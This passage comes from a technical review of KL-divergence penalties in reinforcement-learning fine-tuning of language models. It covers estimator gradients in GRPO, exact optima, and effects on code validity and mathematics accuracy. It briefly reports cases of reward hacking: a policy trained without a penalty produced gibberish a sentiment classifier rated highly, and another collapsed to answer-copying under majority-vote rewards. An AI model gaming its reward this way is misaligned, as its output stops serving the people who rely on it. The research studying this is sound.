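In the same experiments, varying the wording and the required format of the prompts also delayed collapse. The baseline runs broke down after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while the runs with varied prompts and no KL term were still improving after 2,000. The varied-prompt runs did not avoid collapse entirely, but they had higher accuracy than any of the baselines. If another method can stabilise training with less loss of accuracy, the argument for a strong penalty in mathematics is weaker.

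Shah and colleagues tested a KL coefficient of exactly zero. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on CodeIO, a set of puzzles in which the model reads a short program and predicts its output from an input, or an input from its output. The task resembles mathematics because the model reasons freely and then gives a short answer, without having to write a program. All samples came from the current policy. Of the variants they tried, training without a penalty gave the best test performance.

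All the penalised variants in that experiment used β = 0.1, twenty times the value that Chen and colleagues used for optimisation modelling. A penalty this strict was always likely to perform worse than no penalty. An output whose log-ratios add up to 10 loses one point, which is the entire reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. Over 1,000 tokens, a total of 10 means an average log-ratio of only 0.01, or tokens that are about 1 per cent more likely than under the reference model.

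### Whether the penalty did what its formula implied

A more serious objection to these comparisons is that the KL term in many training programs does not push the policy in the direction its formula implies, so a bad result "with KL" may reflect a faulty implementation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) pointed out early that when samples come from the current policy, GRPO's penalty has the right average value but the wrong gradient.

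The exact divergence is too expensive to compute, because it would require a sum over all possible outputs. Training programs estimate it from the tokens they sample. For one token, let

r = π_ref(token) / π(token)

The two common estimators are

k1 = −log r

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k3 is the expression from Partial KL, with the reference model in the numerator as in GRPO. Averaged over tokens that the current policy samples, both estimators equal the reverse KL divergence, but k3 usually varies less, which is why many programs prefer it.

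A program can put the estimate in either of two places. In the reward, it subtracts β times the estimate from the token's score and treats the result as a fixed number, so training avoids tokens that carry a high charge. In the loss, the optimiser differentiates the formula itself. The full gradient needs to account for two effects of a change in the weights, because the change alters the penalty on each token and also how often the policy samples that token:

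∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

Here k is either estimator, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term on the right, while putting it in the reward gives only the second.

For k1, ∇k1 equals ∇log π because the reference model's weights are frozen. This term averages to zero because the token probabilities always sum to one, so the second term is the whole gradient. Putting k1 in the reward therefore works as intended, while putting it in the loss adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

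For k3, the first term is the average of (1 − r) · ∇log π. The part without r again averages to zero, leaving −E[r · ∇log π]. Multiplying by r turns an average over the policy's tokens into one over the reference model's tokens, so this is the gradient of the forward KL. Using k3 in the loss therefore penalises the policy for assigning low probability to tokens that the reference model would produce. Tang and Munos (2025) derive the same result in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, although they call this direction the reverse KL. They describe any restraint it provides as incidental.

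Putting k3 in the reward gives the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, so training reduces the reverse KL while increasing the forward KL. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss cancels the error, because the two terms add up to the reverse KL gradient.

The table shows this calculation for a single position, with all other tokens treated as one. Each number is the expected push on a token's probability before multiplying by β. "Back" means towards the reference model. The last column gives the outcome when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics.

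| Estimator and place | Expected gradient | Token risen from 0.02 to 0.10 | Token fallen from 0.10 to 0.02 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL, as intended | 1.69 back | 1.69 back | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in loss | Forward KL at each token | 0.89 back | 4.08 back | Stable |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | 0.81 back | 2.39 away | Collapse |

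The bottom row shows how a penalty can drive a policy away from its reference model. When the policy samples the token whose probability has fallen to 0.02, r is 5 and k3 is 2.39. Subtracting k3 from the reward penalizes the token, so training makes it even rarer. k1 for the same token is −1.61, so subtracting it raises the reward, and training makes the token more likely again.

k3 in the loss, the third row, is GRPO's standard penalty. It restrains a token that has become more likely only about half as strongly as the intended penalty, and the gap widens as the token drifts further, because its factor 1 − r can never exceed 1 while −log r has no upper limit. This may be why *Magistral* found that policies diverge regardless. On the other hand, it pulls hard against abandoning the reference model's habits, which could hinder a policy that is learning to stop making mistakes. He and colleagues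 define their KL loss in this form, so their ablation is evidence against GRPO's standard penalty and may not carry over to a correct reverse KL penalty.

Correcting the gradient for each token separately still omits part of it, because an early token affects which tokens come later and therefore their penalties. Tang and Munos show that the correct version penalizes each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that point to the end of the output, as the basic version of REINFORCE++ does. They also show that putting half the square of log r in the loss gives the right gradient for each token, but this too omits the effect on later tokens.

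### What remains when the gradient is right

The size of the error depends on how far the policy has moved. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss in one run and a correct token-level gradient in another. The two runs reached similar rewards for the same amount of drift. When two distributions are close, forward and reverse KL are nearly equal, so it hardly matters which one the program reduces. The two methods gave different results in a second experiment, which trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The policy started far from its reference model, and k3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL. Tang and Munos suspect that long reasoning runs may resemble this second case, and *DAPO* justifies dropping the penalty on the grounds that the policy moves far in such runs.

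Shah and colleagues compared k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, with k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. With k1 in the reward, the Qwen model scored 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. The Llama model's gains were 16 and 4 per cent respectively. Some of the harm that researchers have attributed to KL penalties was therefore probably due to the estimator.

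But correcting the estimator did not make a strong penalty useful. Shah and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 1, and accuracy rose as β fell in both stable arrangements. The CodeIO result was similar. So the case for dropping a strong penalty still holds when samples are fresh and the goal is to get single answers right. These mathematics runs give no direct comparison for the correct penalty at values of β between zero and 0.05, where most practical settings lie.

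Yao and colleagues compared training without a penalty, with k3 in the loss, and with their corrected penalty. The corrected method computes GRPO's advantage from the checker's reward, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end. The table gives pass@16, in per cent, as a simple average over their six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before RL | No KL | k3 in loss | Corrected KL |
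|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

Training with the corrected penalty outperformed training without a penalty in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On the largest model, the standard GRPO penalty lowered the average by almost 3 points, whereas the corrected one raised it by 8. This illustrates the objection about estimators, because a test of the standard penalty alone would have made KL regularisation itself look harmful. On the 4-billion-parameter model, though, even the standard penalty raised the average by 9 points, so a faulty gradient does not always do harm.

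These numbers are the best evidence against dropping the penalty in mathematics, but they have weaknesses. The pass@16 metric favours models whose attempts differ, so a higher score does not mean a typical answer was better. Some results also look erratic. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with k3 in the loss scored 51 per cent, while the 30-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 22 per cent. The reported error ranges come from resampling answers from trained models, so they leave out differences between training runs. Other researchers need to repeat the comparison before it can overturn the usual practice.

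Yao and colleagues also found that training collapsed for all three models when they subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO normalised the group. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only in the penalty, which is β times each answer's total log-ratio. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels β, so a tiny penalty produces advantages as large as those from a difference between right and wrong answers. Shah and colleagues found that k1 belongs in the reward, but their algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, so the two results need not conflict. A researcher who compared training with and without KL in GRPO this way could easily blame KL regularisation itself for the collapse.

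The case for dropping the penalty is weakest when the samples are old. Large training systems often generate answers on some machines while others update the weights, so the answers come from a policy several updates out of date. Shah and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Without a penalty, training could become unstable. With a small penalty (β = 0.005, the same as Chen and colleagues used), it was stable for both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. This benefit has nothing to do with an unreliable reward model, since the updates can be too erratic to learn from even when the checker is perfectly accurate.

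### Why mathematics can tolerate the change

Mathematical reasoning also has few requirements for the form of an output. Hu, Zhang and colleagues extract the text between two answer tags, compare it with the known answer, and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The checker can read the answer even if the reasoning before the tags is clumsy, repetitive or partly wrong. *DAPO* simplifies the task further by rewriting the training problems so that every answer is an integer, which leaves the policy only a few characters to format correctly. For instance, a problem whose answer was (3 + √5)/2 would be rewritten so that its answer is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10.

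The reward is enough to teach a model the required output format, without a reference model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave no separate reward for formatting, but their base models adopted the format quickly. Every rewarded answer contains the format's tags, so each one makes the model more likely to write them.

Almost every line of a program has to be valid. If each line independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, a 40-line program would fail 18 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a single answer line. A model can also notice a slip in its reasoning, write "wait" or "recheck", and try again, but a fatal error left in the finished program stops the interpreter. The same small loss of precision could therefore go unnoticed in mathematics but cause the lower execution rate that Chen and colleagues found in optimisation modelling.

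The quality of the text can also decline without lowering mathematics scores. *DAPO* reports that overly long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and it changes the weighting of long answers in the loss to discourage this. Such text makes an answer harder to read, but it lowers the score only if the final answer is wrong or missing. A line of gibberish in a program, by contrast, would normally be a syntax error.

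Dropping the penalty does not prevent a model from learning to code. He et al. trained on programming problems as well as mathematics, and their 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, about the same as the strongest open models in their comparison. The score counts only solved problems, so it doesn't distinguish programs that crashed from programs that ran and gave the wrong output. Their starting model had also learned from a much larger reasoning model before RL began. Competition problems mostly call for ordinary Python, while Gurobi's modelling commands are far more specialised, and a general-purpose model has probably seen far fewer examples of them.

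## How a reference model could keep output valid, and how errors enter without it

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model when outputs earn the same reward. Early researchers relied on this to keep text fluent, and it could keep solver code valid in the same way. But in the optimisation experiment, code that failed to run already earned a lower reward, so a policy that had reached the best possible reward would write no such code, with or without a penalty. The extra failures must come from training that stopped before that point, or from patterns that worked on the training problems but failed on new ones. Several explanations of how this could happen are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them.

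### Why early researchers added a penalty

The KL penalty was in use before it became a defence against faulty models of human preference. *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 method by Jaques and colleagues that used the penalty to generate melodies and organic molecules. The method rewarded melodies for following music theory and molecules for being possible to synthesise. The penalty limited how far training could move the model from what it had learned from real examples.

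In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty when training OpenAI's GPT-2 on human judgements. In one task, the policy had to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone. They give three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kinds of text the reward model can evaluate. It was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant.

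They also trained a policy without the KL penalty. The reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which estimated how positive a text was. The policy learned to answer different openings with the same meaningless string, which ended in "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated such text 99.97 per cent positive. Adding an entropy bonus made the strings differ somewhat, but they were still gibberish. Staying close to the reference model kept the text readable in a way that randomness alone did not. This is direct evidence that a policy can stop writing grammatically when the reward does not score grammar and no penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.

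The penalty can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable, as a coding mistake in the same project showed. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. The policy then wrote fluent text of the kind labellers had been told to rate lowest. In optimisation modelling, a penalty might likewise preserve good Python while the equations describe the wrong problem.

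*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested the concern about reward models by training policies to summarise Reddit posts with KL penalties of different strengths. People preferred summaries from lightly optimised policies to those from the starting model. As the policies moved further from that model, the summaries got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

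A later result weakens this reason for the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. At a given distance from the starting policy, the stand-in gave the same score whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty only made this score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. It also widened the gap between the score the policy was trained on and the stand-in's score, so the remaining experiments left it out. The paper warns that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. The result also concerns only reward-model scores, so it does not show that early stopping would protect program syntax equally well.

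### The optimum with a penalty and without one

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

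Substituting this into the objective, the average reward minus β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), cancels the reference model and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only π* maximizes the objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

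The formula is easiest to read as a rule about odds. For two outputs a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

Training multiplies the reference model's odds between two outputs in favour of the one with the higher reward. If their rewards are equal, the odds don't change.

Suppose that, for a given problem, a reference model writes a correct program in the usual style 60 per cent of the time, a correct program in an unusual style 5 per cent of the time, and a broken program 35 per cent of the time. Under the stage-one reward of Chen and colleagues, a correct program in either style earns 3.5 and a broken one earns 0.5, provided the tags are right. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.60 × 33.1 = 19.87, 0.05 × 33.1 = 1.66 and 0.35 × 1.65 = 0.58. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the third row of the table.

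| Policy | Usual correct | Unusual correct | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Optimum at β = 3 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | Practically 0 |
| Optimum at β = 0 | Any share | The remainder | 0 |

With no penalty, the objective is the average reward. Any policy that never writes a broken program reaches the maximum of 3.5, whether it uses only the usual style, only the unusual one or some mixture. The penalty sets the split between the correct styles at 12 to 1, the reference model's odds, however small β is. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the underlying property that a KL penalty gives the objective a single maximum.

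In this example, a strong penalty leaves more broken programs in the optimum than no penalty does. At the value Chen and colleagues used, β = 0.005, the formula multiplies the odds of a broken program by exp(−600), which is effectively zero. Their algorithm rescales rewards, which changes the exponent but barely affects the conclusion. Wherever a correct program is possible, the optimum therefore contains no broken programs, with or without their full penalty. The difference they measured on OptMATH, about 16 points, must have another cause.

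### From the optimum to a real training run

Training may end well before the policy reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal policy's reward in their sentiment test because they knew the reward function exactly. After two million sampled continuations, their policies' rewards were well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. Chen and colleagues trained on only about 80,000 programs. Some of the reference model's broken programs could have survived because training ended before it eliminated them.

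Unfinished training explains why a policy still makes errors, but not why it makes more of them without a penalty. A penalty slows the policy's movement away from the reference model's errors as well as from its correct behavior. Unfinished training could explain the gap only if the policy without a penalty acquired new faults faster than the reward removed them.

Rare faults can survive for a long time because training directly lowers an output's probability only when the policy samples that output. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a small model in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. The model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Two standard RL methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.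 A method that searched for bad completions reduced it much further, with almost the same average reward.

An error that occurs in one program in 10,000 would appear about eight times in Chen and colleagues' whole training run, so the reward would have little chance to remove it. The same is true of the penalty, since it too acts only on sampled tokens. But over a quarter of the programs failed on OptMATH without the penalty. If the policy had failed that often on its training problems, it would have sampled thousands of failures and lost reward for each one. Rare errors could therefore explain the gap only if they became common on the new problems.

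Dropping the penalty can improve validity considerably when the test resembles the training. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter model to write Python functions without a prompt, so testing involved no new problems. Before RL, 56 per cent of the functions compiled. They then trained the model with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, using a reward of 1 for each function that compiled and no KL penalty. The share that compiled rose by a large margin and almost every type of compilation error became rarer, but mostly because the policy wrote one-line functions.

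Under Chen and colleagues' reward, a policy could similarly fall back on trivial programs, since one that runs earns 1.5, one point more than an ambitious program that crashes. The policy trained without a KL penalty evidently did not do this on the hard test problems, because more of its output would have run if it had.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues also trained the model to match the original model's distribution with all non-compiling functions removed. With a pass-or-fail reward, the penalised optimum approaches this distribution as β shrinks towards zero. The share of functions that compiled rose again, while the functions became only slightly shorter and simpler. This is good evidence that a reference model and a validity test can work together, but only indirect evidence for an ordinary KL penalty, which the experiment did not include.

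Policies that earn the same training reward can also differ in how often their programs run on new problems. Suppose the two correct styles in the three-way example always work on the training problems, but on harder problems programs in the usual style run 90 per cent of the time and those in the unusual style 50 per cent. A policy that keeps the reference model's odds of 12 to 1 would have an execution rate of 87 per cent on the harder problems. One that uses the two styles equally would have a rate of 70 per cent, though both earn a perfect training reward. These numbers are invented, but they show how a penalty could protect validity on new problems without changing the training reward.

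This is the most promising explanation for the gap, but nobody has tested it on Chen and colleagues' models. The simplest test would be to measure execution rates on the training problems. If the model trained without a penalty also failed more often on those, the cause would be what it learned in training rather than how well that learning carried over to other problems.

### How fragile code could spread

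Something must still move the policy towards fragile code, and one possible cause is that every token in an output receives equal credit. When a correct answer is the only source of reward, GRPO can only reweight whole outputs, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that this inadvertently rewards incorrect tokens in successful outputs.

The policy can still learn to avoid a harmful line, because training compares programs that contain it with programs that don't, but with eight programs per problem these comparisons are very noisy. If a line makes no difference to the reward, the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out on average, but each batch still shifts that probability a little. The equal credit follows from the algorithm, but the claim that it lets enough bad syntax spread to lower execution rates is conjecture.

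Without a KL penalty, random changes of this kind can build up over training, because nothing moves a solver idiom's probability back towards its value under the reference model. Even a weak penalty, applied throughout training, would limit how far that probability drifts.

The pull is weak, however. At the penalty of about 0.008 per token in the earlier example, an idiom with five such tokens would cost 0.04. Breaking a correct program costs 3 points of reward. An idiom that breaks one program in 75 therefore loses about 0.04 in reward on average, the same as the penalty. If it fails more often than that in training, the reward discourages it more strongly than the penalty does. The penalty is the main restraint only on idioms that hardly ever fail in training, and those can cause many failures in testing only if the new problems are different. (Like the earlier comparison, this ignores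 the rescaling of rewards.)

Drift by itself has no preferred direction. In the simplest model of this kind of training, a policy strengthens the correct style it samples most often, so the usual style would tend to become even more common. Chance could still favour an error-prone style in one run and a reliable one in another. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. If drift caused the failures in the optimisation experiment, a second run without a penalty might well have a noticeably different execution rate.

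The bonus for advanced techniques in the second stage of training could steer the drift towards more elaborate programs, which use more of Gurobi's specialised commands and so offer more opportunities to misuse them. A KL penalty would slow this shift. Chen and colleagues do not report how often each model used these techniques, so this too is conjecture.

The reference model can also supply some of the token-by-token information that the reward lacks. *EP-GRPO* gets this information by combining the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model with the sign of the output's advantage. It treats growing confidence in a token as helpful when the output succeeds and harmful when it fails. By contrast, a KL penalty discourages the policy from favouring a token more than the reference model does, whether or not the output succeeds.

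### Small errors in a long program

A slight loss of precision can have a large effect on a long program. If each token has an independent probability q of containing a fatal error, a program of n tokens runs with probability

(1 − q)^n

If programs are 400 tokens long, about 88 per cent will run at a rate of about 3 fatal errors per 10,000 tokens, and about 73 per cent will run at a rate of about 8. These are close to the execution rates Chen and colleagues measured on OptMATH with and without a penalty. Five more bad tokens in 10,000 would be very hard to notice by reading the code. Longer programs are also less likely to run. At the lower error rate, a program would need nearly 1,000 tokens before its chance of running fell to 73 per cent.

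The assumption of independent errors at a constant rate does not fit the experiment, although the arithmetic is sound. The model trained without the KL penalty wrote 652 programs for MAMO Easy, and all of them ran. Even if each program had only 200 tokens, a rate of 8 fatal errors per 10,000 tokens would have broken about 95 of them. The errors must cluster in the kinds of code that hard problems require.

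The sampling settings also make random slips unlikely. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares every token's probability and then rescales, making likely tokens likelier. They also used a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed to cover 90 per cent of the probability. Applied in the usual order, these settings always choose a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.75 or more. A fatal token can therefore get into a program only where no other token is that likely. This suggests that most failures came from the policy giving wrong tokens a high probability, or from real uncertainty, rather than from unlucky draws.

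Length could matter in another way, though it is probably not the main cause of the failures. Chen and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics that the penalty can restrict how long a policy's answers grow. Without it, long reasoning might use up the limit before the code was complete, and the program would count as a failure. But the Partial KL model was just as free to reason at length, and its programs ran about as often as those of the model with the full penalty.

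### A background remark turned into a constraint

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to irrelevant constraints, though neither of the cases they print contains one. The tyre problem from their appendix can illustrate how such a constraint would make a model unusable. The misreading below is invented; none of their models produced it.

As before, the company has $22,000 to deliver at least 200 tyres, and a trip costs $1,000 for 10 tyres by plane or $700 for 6 by truck. Plane trips also may not outnumber truck trips, because most remote sites lack proper airports. The remark about airports only explains this limit. One of the best plans delivers 204 tyres for $21,800 in 26 trips, 12 by plane and 14 by truck.

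Suppose a policy treats the remark as a ban on planes and adds a constraint that sets the number of plane trips to zero. Delivering 200 tyres by truck alone would take 34 trips and cost $23,800. This is $1,800 over budget, so no plan satisfies all the constraints. Even if the Python code had no errors, the solver would report that no solution exists.

A milder misreading may do less damage. The table shows what happens if the policy outputs a made-up limit on the number of plane trips instead of a ban.

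| Invented limit on plane trips | Result |
|---|---|
| 11 or more | 26 trips, the right answer |
| 10 | 27 trips, a wrong answer |
| 8 or 9 | 28 trips, a wrong answer |
| 7 or fewer | No solution |

This suggests how the habit could spread. If the invented limit doesn't affect a problem's answer, the program returns the right value and earns the full reward, so training reinforces the stray constraint along with the rest of the output. On a problem with a tighter budget, the same habit leads to a wrong answer or no answer. Hard problems often have long descriptions and many requirements, so they probably contain more remarks to misread and leave less room for an extra constraint. A penalty on the equations would discourage constraints that the reference model rarely writes, including those that don't lower the reward in training. This account is consistent with Chen and colleagues' explanation,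 but they have not shown that their model acquired such a habit.

### The reference model's own mistakes

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its strengths. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove that the penalised optimum has the same form as the policy that stays closest to the reference model while reaching a given average reward. They warn that a reference model which gives high probability to unwanted outputs can do considerable harm. For example, a policy held tightly to the 117-million-parameter model that Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues started from would write functions that failed to compile almost half the time.

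In the three-way example, too, the optimum at β = 1 includes some broken programs. Removing the last 3 per cent of them would raise the average reward by about 0.08 but add about 0.10 to the penalty. The penalty does more harm when the reference model is seldom correct. If the reference model wrote a correct program only once in 1,000 attempts, the optimum at β = 1 would be correct only 2 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 it would be correct almost always, although a real training run might produce too few correct programs to learn from.

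A small β does not correct a mistake that leaves the reward unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' delivery problem, omitting the constraint on the choice between vans and electric vehicles does not change the optimal value. If the reference model omitted such a constraint in 40 per cent of its otherwise correct programs, the optimal policy under the penalty would omit it at the same rate for any positive β. Dropping the penalty would not correct the mistake either, because the reward would still be the same with or without the constraint, but the omission could then become more or less common.

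How much the penalty helps therefore depends on what the reference model already does well. Chen and colleagues' starting model solved very few of the OptMATH problems, so its formulations were a poor guide for the policy. Its Gurobi syntax, however, may have been much better.

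## The case for applying the penalty only in part

Chen and colleagues designed Partial KL, which exempts the reasoning from the penalty. Other methods apply the penalty only to certain tokens or outputs, or change its strength during training. Several of these produced more accurate answers than a uniform penalty, but only Chen and colleagues measured how often the output was usable. The other researchers worked mostly on mathematics and reported accuracy, pass@k or answer length.

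### Why a uniform penalty falls mainly on the reasoning

A penalty on every token adds up to more when the policy changes a long passage than when it changes a short one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this to explain a failure in training without answer keys. In the simplest form of such training, the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and every solution that reaches the most common answer earns the reward. The policy can earn more by reasoning better or by giving the same answer to every problem.

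They state their argument as a lemma about the k3 penalty summed over tokens. Every token whose probability has changed adds a positive amount. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a one-token answer. If each reasoning token becomes twice as likely as under the reference model, the sum is 193. If only the answer token changes, from a probability of 0.02 to 0.90, the sum is 2.8. At β = 0.005, the value they used, the penalties are 0.97 and 0.014. The reward depends only on the answer, so changing the answer directly raises the reward with a much smaller penalty.

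The lemma compares the penalties informally and does not prove that training will take the route with the smaller penalty, but the measurements fit it. Under majority voting, the divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. Accuracy eventually fell almost to zero while the overall divergence stayed low, so a low average can hide a large change in a few important tokens.

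Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by stopping the reward from updating the tokens inside the answer box. On Qwen2.5-7B, their full method averaged 43.3 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.2 per cent without this change and 43.9 per cent for training with true answers.

The comparison of penalties gives a reason to exempt the reasoning, since a policy then avoids no penalty by leaving its reasoning unchanged and adjusting only the end of the output. But the experiment did not test that design. It kept the penalty on the reasoning, and the accompanying analysis removes it from the answer, which is nearly the reverse of Partial KL. The collapse also depended on a reward that the policy could get by making its answers agree with each other. Chen and colleagues compared each result with a stored optimal value, so repeating one answer would have brought little reward. Their programs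 were also much longer than a boxed answer, so rewriting one would incur a large penalty under either design, while a small edit, such as a changed coefficient or a reversed inequality, would incur a small one.

### What free reasoning does to the optimum

The exact optimum from the uniform case can be adapted to Partial KL. Write z for the reasoning and c for the equations and code that follow it. If the objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence on c alone, the best policy after a given z is

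π*(c|z) = π_ref(c|z) · exp( r(z, c) / β ) / Z(z)

where Z(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is then the average of β · log Z(z) over the reasoning that the policy writes. Nothing restrains the choice of z, so the optimum uses only reasoning for which Z(z) is as large as possible.

Z(z) is larger when the reference model, given that reasoning, is more likely to write a program with a high reward. Suppose the reference model would write a correct program 90 per cent of the time after one line of reasoning and 10 per cent of the time after another. At β = 0.005, the first is worth about 0.005 × log 9, or 0.011, more. This weakly favours reasoning that leads to code the reference model can already write. It is a good theoretical argument for Partial KL, but it requires the training algorithm to count the code's penalty against the reasoning that led to it. It is unclear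 from Chen and colleagues' description whether theirs did.

Exempting the reasoning from the penalty allows it to be diverse but does not encourage diversity. At the same optimum, if one line of reasoning has the largest Z(z), the policy uses it every time.

### Selecting tokens by the model's confidence

Some methods choose the penalised tokens by how confident the policy is, so they do not need the output to have labelled segments. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, call their method SENT. It applies no penalty where the policy's entropy is above a threshold and a β of 0.5 where it is below. A few low-entropy tokens get a β of 2. These have a high value of

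(log π(token) − its batch average) × (A − its batch average)

where A is the advantage. The product is large when a token was already likely and belonged to a successful answer. Reinforcing such tokens reduces entropy quickly, which is what SENT is meant to prevent.

By default, SENT applies the KL penalty to the roughly 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy and exempts the rest. Its penalty coefficients are 100 and 400 times the β of Chen and colleagues, but they have little effect where the trained and reference models are both nearly certain of the same token, because the divergence there is close to zero.

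The table gives simple averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

| Training | Accuracy | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.9 | 58.6 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, easier problems first | 42.1 | 64.9 |
| GRPO, penalty on low-entropy tokens | 42.3 | 67.0 |
| The same, with the stronger penalty on a few | 43.3 | 67.0 |
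| SENT (penalties and problem order) | 43.8 | 68.7 |

SENT beats GRPO by more than 8 points of accuracy, but the GRPO run was a weak baseline because it left the model less accurate than before training. Presenting easier problems first recovered most of the difference. The ablation also lacks a run with the same large coefficients on every token, so it does not show that selecting tokens by entropy helped.

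In a program, low-entropy tokens probably include brackets, indentation and common commands, so SENT's rule could keep familiar syntax close to the reference model. But the policy may well be uncertain about an unfamiliar solver command, and the rule would then remove the penalty where a mistake is most likely. Cao and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 24.2 per cent of the tasks on average, against 22.6 per cent for GRPO. These scores, too, count only solved tasks.

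Selective KL Anchoring, a method for shortening answers, also selects tokens by confidence. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) subtract the output's average log-probability from each token's and divide by the standard deviation. They then mark the short stretches with the highest totals as core tokens. When a correct answer exceeds a length limit, the method keeps the KL penalty only on the core tokens and adds a separate penalty for excess length. Otherwise, the KL penalty applies to all tokens.

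The exemption makes sense because, if the reference model writes long answers, the KL penalty would otherwise discourage shorter ones. On the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), Selective KL Anchoring and ordinary GRPO both scored 42.3 per cent, but answers averaged 2,023 tokens with Selective KL Anchoring and 4,461 with GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy went from 61.9 per cent before training to 62.7 per cent after, while answers became a quarter as long. The length penalty probably caused most of the shortening, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of lifting the KL penalty.

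The two groups interpret confident tokens very differently. Cao and colleagues found that low-entropy tokens were mostly words such as "the" and "of", which add little to the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues treat stretches of high-probability tokens as the essential reasoning, but warn that repeated errors can be predictable too. The penalty would still apply to such errors, and would discourage them if the reference model rarely made them. Neither group checked whether its rule selects the tokens that a program needs to run, and Zeng and colleagues leave code generation to future work.

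### Separating syntax from strategy

In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct hint that syntax and strategy occupy different tokens. They measure how much a model's next-token probabilities change when its prompt also contains another correct solution to the same problem. In their printed example, a program must find how many connections to remove from a network so that no loops remain. The model's program merges connected points into groups, while the solution in the prompt explores the network one point at a time.

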